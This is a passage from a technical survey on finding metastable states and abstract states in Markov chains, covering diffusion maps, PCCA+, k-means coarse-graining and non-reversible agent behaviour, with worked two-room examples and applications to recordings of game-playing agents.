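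*Markov State Modeling of Sliding Friction* (2016) starts with 100,000 recorded configurations of a simulated chain sliding over a surface. It sorts them into about 100 microstates, then uses PCCA+ to reduce these to five or six sets.

The method needs a clear spectral gap. *Computing reaction rates in bio-molecular systems using discrete macro-states* (2013) points out that without one it is hard to decide how many eigenvectors to use, and that the eigenvectors are hard to compute accurately when many eigenvalues lie very close to 1. The standard version also requires a reversible chain.

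Metastable sets do not always match the categories a person would choose. Wehlitz, Pavliotis and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 particles that move around a ring and gather into clumps (*Data-driven Reduction of Transfer Operators for Particle Clustering Dynamics*). They built a diffusion map from the similarity between snapshots of the simulation, divided the map into regions, and counted transitions between regions over 1,000 runs. One slow pattern stood out, with a time scale of 20.7 time units when the regions were grid squares and 21.4 when k-means defined them.

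In these simulations, four clumps form early and eventually collapse into one. PCCA+ put snapshots with four equal clumps in one group, and snapshots with four unequal clumps in another group with the single-clump snapshots. An observer might have sorted them by the number of clumps instead. Wehlitz and colleagues suggest that unequal clumps could be an early warning of the collapse. But the simulated particles practically never returned from one clump to four, and the researchers had to impose reversibility on their model to apply the method.

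### When one region is much larger than the others

The slowest patterns in a chain can reflect mixing inside a cluster rather than exits from one. According to Nadler and colleagues, spectral clustering can work only if the mean time to leave each cluster is much longer than the slowest mixing time inside any cluster. A single large cluster can violate this condition because mixing inside it may take longer than leaving another cluster.

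Suppose a rarely used passage connects the two-room chain to a corridor of 40 cells, where the agent steps left or right at random. The probability of finding the agent in each corridor cell evens out on a time scale of about 324 steps, compared with 24.5 for switching rooms. Two other patterns inside the corridor are also slower than the switch between rooms. Using the two slowest non-constant eigenvectors to find three clusters would therefore separate the corridor from the rooms and then divide the corridor, leaving the two rooms together.

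Nadler and colleagues noticed this problem in a data set with one large cluster and two small ones, and Nadler and Galun worked out the cause. They drew 1,000 points from three round clouds, one four times as wide as the other two. The first non-constant eigenvector of the similarity walk separated the large cloud from the small pair. The next two described mixing inside the large cloud, and only the fourth separated the small clouds from each other. A standard algorithm that used three eigenvectors, including the constant one, failed for every kernel width. Running k-means on five eigenvectors did not give satisfactory clusters either.

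Another algorithm adjusts the kernel width to the local density, which speeds up the walk where points are sparse. It succeeded when each cloud held a third of the points, but it too failed when the large cloud held 80% of them and was therefore about as dense as the small ones.

As a remedy, Nadler and Galun propose testing each division separately by comparing a region's mixing time with those of its two parts. They tried this on points spread evenly over a large rectangle and two small discs, all connected by narrow tubes. The two discs together had a mixing time of 360, compared with 18 and 28 for each disc alone, so dividing them was justified. The rectangle had a mixing time of 294, compared with 130 and 135 for its two halves, so it stayed whole.

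Maggioni and Murphy revisit the three clouds with a sample in which only the sixth non-constant eigenvector separates the small ones. Their method, learning by unsupervised nonlinear diffusion (LUND), uses diffusion distance at an intermediate lag instead of choosing a few eigenvectors. The lag is long enough for the walk to mix inside each cluster but too short for it to leave. LUND then searches for the centre of each cluster, a point that has many close neighbours and is far, in diffusion distance, from any point with more. Every other point joins the cluster of the nearest point that has more close neighbours than it does.

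They prove that, given the number of clusters, LUND labels every point correctly if the ratio of the largest distance within a cluster to the smallest distance between clusters is below a limit. This limit is the peak density of the sparsest cluster divided by that of the densest. On the three clouds, LUND was nearly perfect over a range of settings, while both versions of spectral clustering failed.

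However, the method succeeded on the three clouds more because of density than because of diffusion distance. Maggioni and Murphy say that the clouds are too close together for their guarantee about the lag to apply, and an older method that combines density with straight-line distance did equally well. The building with the corridor would be harder because the difference between the two rooms has disappeared by the time the corridor has mixed, so no single lag suits both the corridor and the rooms. The corridor also has no density peak to serve as its centre if the agent spends the same share of time in every cell. Someone studying an agent could miss a brief but important situation, such as the last moments before losing a life, because slow variation within a common situation hides it.

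### Looking for changes in the recording directly

*Wasserstein-Based Identification of Metastable States in Time Series Data* (Gentile, Huang and Murphy, 2026) looks for metastable states without using transition matrices or eigenvectors. The method slides a window along a recording and compares the values just before each moment with those just after it. It measures the difference by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of values into the other. Unusually large distances mark change points, which divide the recording into segments. The method then groups segments with similar distributions, and each group is a candidate metastable state.

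The method reported 38 changes in an artificial recording that contained 38, with an average precision and recall of 0.89. (Precision is the share of reported changes that were real, and recall is the share of real changes that the method found.) For a simulated particle in a landscape with two wells, it found one group for each well and one for the transitions between them. In a simulation of valine dipeptide, a small molecule, the nine largest groups covered about 82% of the data. The method did worse on an underwater sound recording, with an average precision of 0.51 and recall of 0.60.

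The method also had difficulty with alanine dipeptide, a similar molecule that switches quickly between states. Some visits to a state lasted only about a dozen recorded points. A window short enough to fit inside such a visit has too few points to estimate a distribution, and a longer one mixes several states. A transition matrix can make better use of short visits because it pools the transitions from all of them.

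Gentile and colleagues also process each coordinate separately and combine the labels afterwards. This is manageable for the three angles that describe valine dipeptide, but the Demon Attack recording has 512 numbers per step. Even with two labels for each number, almost every step could have its own combination.

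## How do cluster centroids become abstract states?

We can turn a diffusion map into abstract states by grouping nearby points and treating each group as one state. Lafon and Lee group the points with k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting points into k clusters. They then average the original transitions to get a small Markov chain over the clusters, and prove a limit on how much the averaging can distort the slow patterns of the original chain.

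### K-means on diffusion coordinates

K-means looks for the clusters S₁, …, S_k with the smallest distortion,

$$D = \sum_i \sum_{x \in S_i} \pi(x)\,\lVert \Psi_t(x) - c(S_i) \rVert^2, \qquad c(S_i) = \sum_{x \in S_i} \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi(S_i)}\,\Psi_t(x).$$

Here Ψ_t(x) is the point for state x, π(S_i) is the share of time the agent spends in cluster S_i, and c(S_i) is the cluster's centroid. The distortion is the average squared distance from a state to its cluster's centroid, weighted by the time the agent spends in each state. If every time step of a long recording contributes one point, this weighting is automatic, because frequently visited states contribute more points.

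The algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the states into k clusters at random.
2. Compute the centroid of each cluster.
3. Assign every state to the cluster with the nearest centroid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state changes cluster.

In the two-room chain at a lag of one, (A, left) has the coordinates (0.96, 0.4, 0.384), and the coordinates of the other three states differ from these only in sign. Suppose the random start puts (A, left) in one cluster and the other three states in another. The squared distance from (A, right) is 1.23 to (A, left) and 1.78 to the centroid of its own cluster, so (A, right) joins (A, left). The two states in room B stay in their cluster. The clusters now match the rooms, the distortion is 0.3075, and another round changes nothing.

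Starting from different clusters can give a worse result. If the initial clusters are the left and right sides, every state has a squared distance of 1.07 to its own centroid and 1.71 to the other. No state changes cluster, so the algorithm stops at a distortion of 1.07, more than three times the best value. Chen and Yang (2019), in *Diffusion K-Means Clustering on Manifolds*, note that finding the best clusters exactly is often computationally intractable. The usual remedy is to run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest distortion.

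### Average futures and real examples

Each coordinate of a state is the amount of a fixed pattern in its forecast, so averaging the coordinates also averages the forecasts. The centroid of room A at a lag of one therefore represents the average of the first two rows of the transition matrix, (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01). This is the right forecast for someone who knows the agent is in room A but not which side it is on. In their clustering problem, Sun and colleagues likewise give each cluster one probability distribution over next states and aim to make it as close as possible to the forecasts of the cluster's members.

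Neither state in room A has this forecast, since an agent on the left is more likely to be on the left one step later. A centroid is usually not a real state, and in a game there may be no screen that corresponds to it. Lafon and Lee raise this problem for data such as gene measurements, where a mixture of several items may have no meaning. They define the diffusion centre of a cluster S as the actual state nearest its centroid:

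$$u(S) = \arg\min_x \lVert \Psi_t(x) - c(S) \rVert^2.$$

They applied this to their 1,004 words from *Science News*, which k-means had sorted into 100 clusters. The diffusion centre of each cluster was a single word that could serve as its label, and they suggested using these words to index documents.

For a game-playing agent, the diffusion centre is a moment in the recording that a person can look at, but it also has details irrelevant to the cluster. In the two-room chain, both sides of a room are equally close to the room's centroid, so either could be the diffusion centre. Someone who saw only (A, left) might conclude that the cluster represents being on the left. Looking at several states near the centroid makes this mistake less likely.

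### The coarse-grained chain

The clusters become the states of a new Markov chain once we know how often the agent moves between them. Lafon and Lee average the original transition probabilities, again in proportion to the time spent in each state:

$$\tilde p_t(S_j|S_i) = \sum_{x \in S_i} \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi(S_i)} \sum_{y \in S_j} p_t(y|x).$$

The coarse-grained chain's transition probability from S_i to S_j is the probability that an agent in cluster S_i is in cluster S_j after t steps, if all we know about its starting state is the cluster. For the two rooms, the chain stays in the same room with probability 0.98 at a lag of one. Its stationary distribution matches the share of time the agent spends in each cluster. If the original chain is reversible, so is the coarse-grained one.

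Averaging loses nothing if all the states in a cluster have the same probability of moving to each of the other clusters. A chain with this property is **lumpable** with respect to those clusters. The sequence of clusters is then a Markov chain, and *State aggregations in Markov chains and block models of networks* (2020) explains that the smaller transition matrix simulates it exactly. The two-room chain is lumpable by room because the agent leaves a room with probability 0.02 from either side.

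The chain is also lumpable by position, because the agent changes sides with probability 0.3 in either room. Grouping by position gives an exact Markov chain that contains no information about the room, so lumpability doesn't guarantee that the clusters capture the slow behaviour. *Entrograms and coarse graining of dynamics on complex networks* (2017) describes a general tension between capturing slow behaviour and keeping the small chain exactly Markovian. Clusters that follow the slow patterns usually don't give an exactly Markovian chain.

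The earlier example of two rooms joined by a doorway shows the problem. K-means puts the doorway in the same cluster as room A, and the agent can reach room B only from the doorway, with probability 0.3. The agent is in the doorway for one in 36 of the steps it spends in this cluster, so the averaged probability of moving to room B is 0.3/36, or about 0.008. But an agent that has just arrived from room B is in the doorway, so it goes straight back with probability 0.3.

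The coarse-grained chain still gives the correct average length of a visit to this cluster, 120 steps, but it does not show that 30% of the visits last only one step. It also underestimates the time scale on which the starting cluster's influence fades, giving 35 steps instead of 49.5. At a lag of ten, the estimate improves to 47.5 because brief visits to the doorway matter less.

### Lafon and Lee's theorem

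Lafon and Lee's theorem covers chains that are not lumpable. Take an eigenvector ψ_l of the original chain, with eigenvalue λ_l, and replace its scores in each cluster with their weighted average. Call the result ψ̃_l, and write P̃ for the transition matrix of the coarse-grained chain at lag t. Then

$$\tilde P\,\tilde\psi_l = \lambda_l^t\,\tilde\psi_l + f_l, \qquad \sum_i \pi(S_i)\,f_l(S_i)^2 \le 2D.$$

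If the error f_l were zero and ψ̃_l were nonzero, the averaged scores would be an exact eigenvector of the small chain. The theorem limits the squared error to at most twice the k-means distortion, so reducing the distortion tightens the guarantee that the small chain keeps the patterns of the large one.

The proof starts with the averaging error for a single state z in cluster S_i, which is p̃_t(S_j|S_i) minus the true probability of going from z to S_j. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products, shows that this error can be large only if z is far in diffusion distance from other members of its cluster. With suitable weights, the squared errors summed over all states and clusters are at most the average squared distance between two states drawn independently from the same cluster. That average is twice the mean squared distance to the centroid, which gives the bound 2D.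 Applying the same inequality again extends the bound to the eigenvectors.

The guarantee is useful only for eigenvectors whose |λ_l|^t is much larger than √D. For example, grouping the two-room chain by position makes the average room score zero in both clusters. A list of zeros satisfies the equation exactly but gives no information. Here √D is 1.03 and the eigenvalue is 0.96, so the condition fails.

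When we group by room at a lag of one, √D is 0.55, not much smaller than the eigenvalue, 0.96. The theorem bounds the error by 0.78, although the actual error is zero because the chain is lumpable. At a lag of ten, √D is only 0.00013, far below the eigenvalue's tenth power, 0.66, so the guarantee is strong. Wehlitz and colleagues distinguish this error, which comes from reducing the chain and would remain with unlimited data, from the error in estimating the transition probabilities.

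### Why low distortion means staying together

K-means only compares futures, so it is not obvious that its clusters should be hard to leave. For a reversible chain and the 1/π-weighted distance, an exact identity connects the two:

$$D = \operatorname{Tr}(P^{2t}) - \sum_i \tilde p_{2t}(S_i|S_i).$$

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it adds up the probability that an agent starting in each state is there again after 2t steps. The other term, the staying sum, adds up the probability that an agent starting in each cluster is in that cluster after 2t steps. The trace doesn't depend on the clusters, so minimizing the distortion for a given number of clusters is the same as maximizing the staying sum.

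To derive the identity, we first multiply the coordinates of two states x and z and add the products. By the spectral theorem that expresses forecasts in terms of eigenvectors,

$$\Psi_t(x) \cdot \Psi_t(z) = \sum_{j \ge 1} \lambda_j^{2t}\,\psi_j(x)\,\psi_j(z) = \frac{p_{2t}(z|x)}{\pi(z)} - 1.$$

The lag doubles from t to 2t because each point contributes a factor λ_j^t, and multiplying the two gives λ_j^{2t}. The product measures how much the t-step forecasts from x and z overlap. Because the chain is reversible, we can follow it t steps forwards from x to a shared destination, then t steps backwards to z.

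As for any set of points, the mean squared distance to the centroids is the mean squared length of the points minus the mean squared length of the centroids:

$$D = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\lVert\Psi_t(x)\rVert^2 - \sum_i \pi(S_i)\,\lVert c(S_i)\rVert^2.$$

If we set z = x in the product and average over all states, we get the mean squared length of the points, Tr(P^{2t}) − 1. If we instead average the product over all pairs of states within each cluster, we get the mean squared length of the centroids, which is the staying sum minus one. The ones cancel when we subtract these two quantities, which leaves the identity.

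For the two-room chain at t = 1, the trace is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, 1 + 0.9216 + 0.16 + 0.1475 = 2.229. After two steps, the agent is in its starting room with probability 0.9608, which includes the small chance that it left and returned. It is on its starting side with probability 0.58.

| Two clusters | Staying sum | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Room A and room B | 1.9216 | 0.3075 |
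| One state and the other three | 1.410 | 0.819 |
| Left and right | 1.16 | 1.069 |

The values in the last column match those from the coordinates. No other pair of clusters can have a larger staying sum than the two rooms. *Dynamical systems and complex networks* (2024) gives a theorem that the staying sum for m clusters cannot exceed the sum of the m largest eigenvalues at the same lag. For two clusters and two steps, that limit is 1 + 0.96² = 1.9216, which the rooms reach because the slow eigenvector is constant within each room.

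Sun and colleagues state the link to metastability for reversible chains with finitely many states, but they use the probability of staying in a cluster for one step and the unweighted distance. With the 1/π weights, k-means at a lag of one maximizes the sum, over clusters, of the probability that the agent is in the same cluster two steps later. The two criteria agree in the two-room chain, where the weights are all equal and the rooms also have the highest one-step sum, 1.96. They can disagree in other chains. For example, an agent that alternates between two groups of states is never in its starting group after one step but always is after two.

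*Spectral partitioning for k-block averaging kernels of finite Markov chains* (Choi and Wang, 2026) shows that the two-step staying sum minus one equals the chi-square information that the state after one step carries about the starting cluster. For k clusters, this information is k − 1 before the first step, and it is zero if the state and the starting cluster are independent. In the two-room chain, it falls from 1 to 0.92 after one step for the room, and from 1 to 0.16 for the position.

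Choi and Wang look for the opposite of metastable clusters. They design faster sampling algorithms that repeatedly redraw the state at random within its cluster. This helps most when the chain's own steps already move it quickly between clusters, so they run k-means on the eigenvectors with the smallest squared eigenvalues. K-means can therefore produce either kind of cluster, depending on which coordinates it receives.

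### The number of clusters and the lag

K-means returns as many clusters as we request, whether or not the process has that many metastable sets. The lowest possible distortion for the two-room chain depends on both the number of clusters and the lag:

| Lag t | 1 cluster | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 4 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.229 | 0.307 | 0.154 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.790 | 0.0073 | 0.0037 | 0 |
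| 10 | 0.442 | 0.000000016 | 0.000000008 | 0 |

The distortion always reaches zero when each state has its own cluster, so we can't choose the number of clusters by minimizing it. Instead, we can look for the point where adding clusters no longer reduces the distortion much. At a lag of zero, no such point exists because all states are equally far apart and every division into two clusters is as good as any other. From a lag of one onwards, adding the second cluster reduces the distortion by far the most.

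Chen and Yang turn this idea into a rule by adding a penalty for each cluster. A very small penalty gives every point its own cluster, and a very large one puts all the points in one cluster. They choose the number of clusters that stays best over the widest range of penalties, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the two-room chain at a lag of one, two clusters are best for any penalty between 0.15 and 0.92. At a lag of three, the range widens to between 0.004 and 0.78.

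The rule does not always give a clear answer. Chen and Yang tried it on a similarity walk over simulated points that formed a disc and two rings. To make the problem solvable, they allowed fractional memberships during the calculation. The two-cluster and three-cluster solutions each lasted over a wide range of penalties.

Markov Stability, a related method for networks, does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance. *Flow-Based Network Analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome* uses it to find groups of neurons in a worm's nervous system. The method scores a clustering by the probability that a random walker is in the same cluster at the start and after a time t, minus the probability expected by chance. For the two-room chain after two steps, the score is 0 for one cluster, 0.46 for the two rooms, 0.38 for the best three clusters and 0.31 for four. Unlike the staying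 sum, this score gives more weight to clusters where the walker spends more time. *Multiscale dynamical embeddings of complex networks* (2018) finds that grouping the nodes of a symmetric network by the similarity of their dynamics at time t amounts to maximizing Markov Stability at time 2t, the same doubling of time as in the distortion identity.

The lag affects what the clusters represent even if their number stays the same. Sun and colleagues simulated a particle in an energy landscape, recorded a million positions at intervals of 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 time units, and divided the positions into four clusters each time. At short intervals, diffusion distance changed steeply within clusters because the embedding mostly captured fast local movement. At longer intervals, it captured the slower switches between metastable sets.

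The number of clusters can also fall as the lag grows because the process itself changes. *Dynamical systems and complex networks* gives the example of a landscape with four wells, one of which disappears during the simulation. There are four clusters at short lags but three at long ones, because particles from that well disperse.

### Hard and soft assignment

K-means gives each state exactly one label, so we can read a recording as a sequence of clusters, count the moves between them and measure how long each visit lasts. But the label doesn't show whether a state is deep inside its cluster or close to another one. *Optimal partition and effective dynamics of complex networks* (E, Li and Vanden-Eijnden) chooses hard clusters by how well the small chain predicts the original one, and recovers the lumpable clusters when these exist. *Probabilistic framework for network partition* (Li, Liu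 and E) extends this method by giving each state a probability of belonging to each cluster.

The doorway shows what soft assignment can gain. With its memberships from PCCA+, 0.7 in room A and 0.3 in room B, the expected memberships one step later follow exactly from the present ones through the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.994 & 0.006 \\ 0.014 & 0.986 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.98, so it reproduces the true time scale of 49.5 steps, whereas the hard clusters give 35 at the same lag. However, its entries no longer count moves between two groups of states. The agent can't get from room A to room B in a single step, so the entry of 0.006 doesn't mean that it enters room B from room A in 0.6% of steps.

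Sarich, Schütte and Vanden-Eijnden, in *Optimal Fuzzy Aggregation of Networks*, also use soft memberships to build a small chain. They then convert it back into a transition matrix over all the original states, which can be compared directly with the original chain.

Another option is to leave some states without a cluster. In the example of the vanishing well, *Dynamical systems and complex networks* uses an algorithm called SEBA, which computes a membership for each region of the landscape and leaves the regions between wells unassigned. *Spectral Map for Slow Collective Variables, Markovian Dynamics, and Transition State Ensembles* (2024) instead allows metastable states to overlap. A molecule in the overlap has similar chances of ending up in either state, so the overlap marks where transitions happen. In a recording of an agent, these in-between states may be the most interesting part,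 because play could still end up in either cluster.

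## What changes when an agent's behaviour runs in one direction?

The formula that turns diffusion distance into coordinates requires a reversible chain, in which the agent moves from x to y as often as from y to x. Few purposeful agents behave like this. An agent that has learned a route through a maze walks from the start to the goal and is reset to the start when the episode ends. It passes through each doorway on the route in only one direction, so its chain is not reversible.

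Heading for a goal doesn't by itself make an agent's chain non-reversible. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott, 2025) considers a walker on a line of 200 positions that steps towards one end with probability 0.52. In the long run, the walker must cross each point on the line equally often in both directions, so its chain is reversible despite the bias. A non-reversible chain needs a loop, in which the agent returns by a different route. The reset at the end of an episode closes such a loop, and so does a routine such as clearing a wave of demons, waiting, and facing the next wave.

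### Patterns that rotate

One-way behaviour can give the transition matrix complex eigenvalues. Consider an agent that starts at s, goes to a or b with probability 1/2 each, goes from either one to the goal g, and then returns to s. Its transition matrix has the eigenvalues 1, 0 and −0.5 ± 0.87i, where i is the square root of −1. A complex eigenvalue describes a rotating pattern. Its size is the fraction of the pattern that remains after each step, and its angle is how far the pattern rotates. Here the size is 1 and the angle is 120 degrees, so the pattern repeats every three steps and never fades.

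Koltai, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal data-driven estimation of generalized Markov state models for non-equilibrium dynamics*, simulated a noisier loop in which a force pushes a particle clockwise around a ring of seven wells. The slowest pair of eigenvalues was 0.803 ± 0.261i per time unit. The corresponding pattern takes about 20 time units to go round once but shrinks to 37% of its strength in about 6, so it mostly fades before the particle completes a circuit.

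Eigenvectors can also stop being perpendicular, and then the mixed terms in the squared distance no longer cancel. In some chains, there aren't even enough eigenvectors to go round. The matrix

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

has a uniform stationary distribution and the eigenvalues 1, 0 and 0. Putting these into the reversible formula would give a distance of zero between any two states after one step. But the first two rows are plainly different, and the diffusion distance between them is 1.41.

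### One step forward, one step back

Singular vectors solve this problem. The proof for reversible chains used the rescaled matrix a(x,y) = √(π(x)/π(y)) p(y|x), which was symmetric. For other chains it isn't, but every matrix has a singular value decomposition,

$$a(x,y) = \sum_{j \ge 0} \sigma_j\,u_j(x)\,v_j(y).$$

The u_j are perpendicular patterns over starting states, the v_j are perpendicular patterns over destinations, and the singular values σ_j are never negative. The mixed terms cancel again because the v_j are perpendicular, which leaves

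$$D_1^2(x,z) = \sum_{j \ge 1} \sigma_j^2\,\big(\psi_j(x) - \psi_j(z)\big)^2, \qquad \psi_j = \frac{u_j}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

These ψ_j are also eigenvectors, though of a different chain. Let p\*(z|y) = π(z)p(y|z)/π(y), the probability that an agent now in y was in z one step earlier. This is the time-reversed chain. Multiplying the rescaled matrix by its own transpose gives

$$\sum_y a(x,y)\,a(z,y) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi(z)}}\;\sum_y p(y|x)\,p^*(z|y).$$

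The left side has the eigenvectors u_j with eigenvalues σ_j². The sum on the right is the probability of going from x to z by taking one step forward and then one step of the time-reversed chain. Undoing the rescaling shows that the ψ_j are the eigenvectors of this forward-backward chain, which is reversible even if the agent's own chain is not. The identity that links k-means distortion to how often the chain stays in a cluster therefore still holds if we use the forward-backward chain to measure staying. If the agent's chain is reversible, p\* equals p, and one step of the forward-backward chain is two ordinary steps of the agent's chain.

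Sun and colleagues use singular functions for the same reason, and present their method as generalising the diffusion map to non-reversible processes. They leave out the 1/π weight, so the backward step has this interpretation only if the agent visits all states equally often.

Singular vectors give exact diffusion distances but not the time scales, because raising the singular values to a power does not give the distances at a longer lag. Each lag therefore needs a new decomposition. For example, the three-state matrix above has a singular value of 0.58 besides the trivial 1, yet all its diffusion distances are zero after two steps.

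The starting patterns and the destination patterns can also differ. Koltai and colleagues interpret them as pairs of sets, one at the start and one at the end, where nearly everything in the first set moves to the second and nearly everything in the second came from the first. They call these coherent sets. In one example, three wells slide sideways until the left one is where the middle one began. A particle ends up in the well it started in with probability 0.70 to 0.79, and the singular vectors identify all three wells even though they move.

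### Sharing a future without staying together

The word "cluster" can mean states that share a future or states that the agent stays among. In the loop, a and b both lead to g, so they share a future and their diffusion distance is zero. K-means with three clusters returns {s}, {a, b} and {g} with zero distortion. But an agent in a or b always leaves the pair on the next step. Only the forward-backward chain stays in the pair, because a single step of it from a goes forward to g and then back to a or b.

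Reversibility doesn't remove the difference. Suppose a and b both lead to c, and c leads to a or b with probability 1/2 each. This chain is reversible, and the agent spends half its time in c. We can divide the three states into two clusters in two essentially different ways:

| Two clusters | Distortion at lag one | Sum of one-step staying probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c} | 0 | 0 |
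| {a, c} and {b} | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Diffusion k-means produces the first clustering, in which the agent changes cluster at every step. Maximizing the probability that the agent stays in its cluster for one step gives the second clustering, or its mirror image with b and c together, and so groups states with completely different next moves.

Sun and colleagues state that, for reversible chains with finitely many states, their clustering problem is equivalent to maximizing the sum of one-step staying probabilities. This example contradicts the statement as it stands. The contradiction remains without the 1/π weight, because a and b still have identical forecasts and the first division still has zero distortion. The example also doesn't depend on strict alternation, since the two criteria still disagree if the agent stays where it is with probability 0.1 at each step.

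Negative eigenvalues make the two criteria disagree. This chain has the eigenvalue −1, which counts against one-step staying. The diffusion distance depends on squared eigenvalues, so −1 contributes as much to it as +1 would. With the 1/π weight, the two criteria nearly agree if every eigenvalue is close to 0 or 1, since squaring then changes little. Strongly metastable systems observed at a suitable lag have such eigenvalues, so the statement is a reasonable guide for molecules.

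For non-reversible chains, Sun and colleagues claim only that their method groups states with similar future paths. Their Demon Attack clusters should be read only as such groups unless the agent also stays in them. The diagonal of the coarse-grained transition matrix gives the probability of staying in each cluster, so it can be used to check this. For the three clusters of the loop, every diagonal entry is zero.

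### Averaging the two directions

Another approach replaces the agent's chain with a reversible one. Bouvrie and Maggioni (2012), in *Multiscale Markov Decision Problems*, build a diffusion map for an agent from the average of its chain and the time-reversed chain, following Fan Chung's construction for directed graphs. At each step, the averaged chain is equally likely to follow the original chain or the time-reversed one.

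Averaging keeps the stationary distribution and makes the eigenvalues real and the eigenvectors perpendicular. It also preserves the one-step probability of staying in any cluster, because in the long run an agent enters a cluster as often as it leaves, so it is a sensible choice for finding regions that are hard to leave.

The averaged chain loses the order of events. An agent that starts the loop at s is certain to be in a or b ten steps later, but the averaged chain gives this a probability of only 1/3. Averaging also makes the distance depend on the past. If the agent always reaches a from one place and b from another, the averaged chain separates the two states even when their futures are identical. Bouvrie and Maggioni's coordinates also differ from diffusion distance because they do not divide the eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix by √π. Two states with the same forecast in the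 averaged chain can therefore get different coordinates if the agent visits one more often.

The method needs a stationary distribution that covers every state, so Bouvrie and Maggioni remove states where the process ends and add a small probability of jumping to a random state. They also distinguish bottlenecks found under a random policy, which reflect the layout of the environment, from those found under a goal-directed policy, which also reflect the rewards.

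Schüler and colleagues arrive at the same averaged chain from slow feature analysis, which looks for quantities that change as little as possible from one step to the next. Symmetry did not stop the features for their biased walker from being flat near its goal and very large in places it rarely visited. The walker visits the position furthest from the goal about eight million times less often than the goal itself, and a feature's value in a state can be as large as 1/√π because its mean square under π must be 1.

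The eigenvectors of a diffusion map have the same normalisation. A plot of a competent agent's states may therefore show most of its behaviour in a small area and its rare detours spread over the rest. K-means is less affected than a person reading the plot, because it weights each state by π.

Schüler and colleagues then tested how well a few features could reproduce the optimal value function, the expected future reward from each state. Features from goal-directed behaviour did worse than those from random behaviour, and features from an agent that avoided the goal did better. Multiplying the features by √π helped goal-directed agents on the line, but mostly hurt on a 20 by 20 grid unless the agent also explored more where its actions had similar values. The environments were small and had exactly known transition probabilities, so the size of the effect in a large network is unknown.

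### Schur vectors for PCCA+

PCCA+, which gives each state a degree of membership in every metastable set, needs real vectors that span the slow patterns. A Schur decomposition provides real, perpendicular vectors that do this, with two vectors replacing each complex pair of eigenvectors. *Computing the minimal rebinding effect for non-reversible processes* (2020) describes *GenPCCA* as using these Schur vectors in the otherwise unchanged PCCA+ algorithm. For a reversible chain, the Schur vectors are the eigenvectors.

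The transition matrix maps the space spanned by the chosen Schur vectors into itself, so the same few vectors work at every lag, which is an advantage over singular vectors. *The Kramers turnover in terms of a macro-state projection on phase space* (2024) uses memberships built from such a space to estimate how fast a process leaves each set. However, a single Schur vector need not have its own time scale, the cut-off must not split a complex-conjugate pair of eigenvalues, and the sets may not be metastable. If we select eigenvalues by size, we again get the sets {s}, {a, b} and {g} for the loop.

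*Markov State Modeling of Sliding Friction* applies standard PCCA+ to a system outside equilibrium and accepts that this overestimates some rates of exchange. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Cycle Detection in Non-reversible Markov Processes* (2016) looks for rare circular jumps between metastable sets, and argues that substituting the nearest reversible chain destroys the feature one wants to find.

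### What to do when an episode ends

If we count the jump from the end of one game to the start of the next as an ordinary transition, every policy has a unique stationary distribution, provided that episodes have a finite average length and all restart in the same way. Huang (2020) proves this in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

However, the agent's position may never settle to this distribution. Huang ran many simulated robots in parallel and tracked the distribution of their states over time. The distribution settled after about two average episode lengths for a hopping robot and about 24 for a humanoid, but oscillated indefinitely for a running robot called HalfCheetah. Adding a random wait before each episode, averaging about one episode in length, made the distributions for the humanoid and HalfCheetah settle within three episode lengths. Without a change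 like this, the mixing time can be infinite, and the error bounds of Sun and colleagues depend on it.

A drawback of counting resets as transitions is that a win and a loss are at a diffusion distance of zero from each other, because every final state leads to the same starting situation. At longer lags, the states shortly before the end also start to look alike, since the agent will soon be in a new game whatever happens.

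Excluding the jumps avoids this but biases the data. At a lag of 100, the last 100 steps of each Demon Attack game have no partner in the same game, so up to 13,000 of the 47,936 steps are lost as starting points. These steps lead up to the player's defeat.

Theoretical work often uses an artificial reset instead. If the agent returns to the start with probability 1 − γ at every step, where γ is the discount factor, the stationary distribution equals the discounted share of visits to each state. *Deep SPI* (2025) and *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) both use this. The drawback for clustering is that the resets multiply every eigenvalue except the first by γ. With γ = 0.99, a pattern that lasts 1,000 steps without resets appears to last about 90.

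Even a correct stationary distribution may describe behaviour poorly, because it combines early and late behaviour into an average that doesn't match any particular moment. The choice of starting points can also change the clusters. When Koltai and colleagues started their particles only in the two outer sliding wells, the singular vectors showed two coherent sets instead of three.

### Measuring the direction of behaviour

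*Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) measures how one-directional a chain is by its entropy production rate, the average evidence, in bits per unit of time, that a film of the process is running forwards. The rate is zero for a reversible chain. For a ring with clockwise jumps at rate 0.3 per second and counterclockwise jumps at rate 0.1, it is (0.3 − 0.1) × log₂(0.3/0.1), or about 0.32 bits per second. The loop through s and g has an infinite rate because backward moves are impossible.

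They applied the measure to a Markov model of mice moving freely in an open arena. The model has five background states, such as grooming and exploring, and behaviour was irreversible in all of them. The rate during social engagement was about double that in the other states.

Vastola and Rajan also counted how many patterns they needed to describe the mice's behaviour beyond a given time scale, using two methods. One used ordinary eigenvectors, and the other used a matrix that combines forward and reversed steps, a continuous-time relative of the forward-backward chain. The combined matrix gave a considerably higher count. They suspect that many of the ordinary eigenvectors point in nearly the same direction, so that a short list of slow eigenvalues makes irreversible behaviour look simpler than it is.

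They suggest studying artificial agents in the same way, but the answer depends on how finely one divides the behaviour. Any settled chain with only two states is reversible, because each move from the first to the second must be followed by a move back. Sorting an agent's states into two clusters will therefore always make its behaviour look reversible, even if the agent only goes round in a circle.

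## How are the distance and the clusters estimated from finite trajectories?

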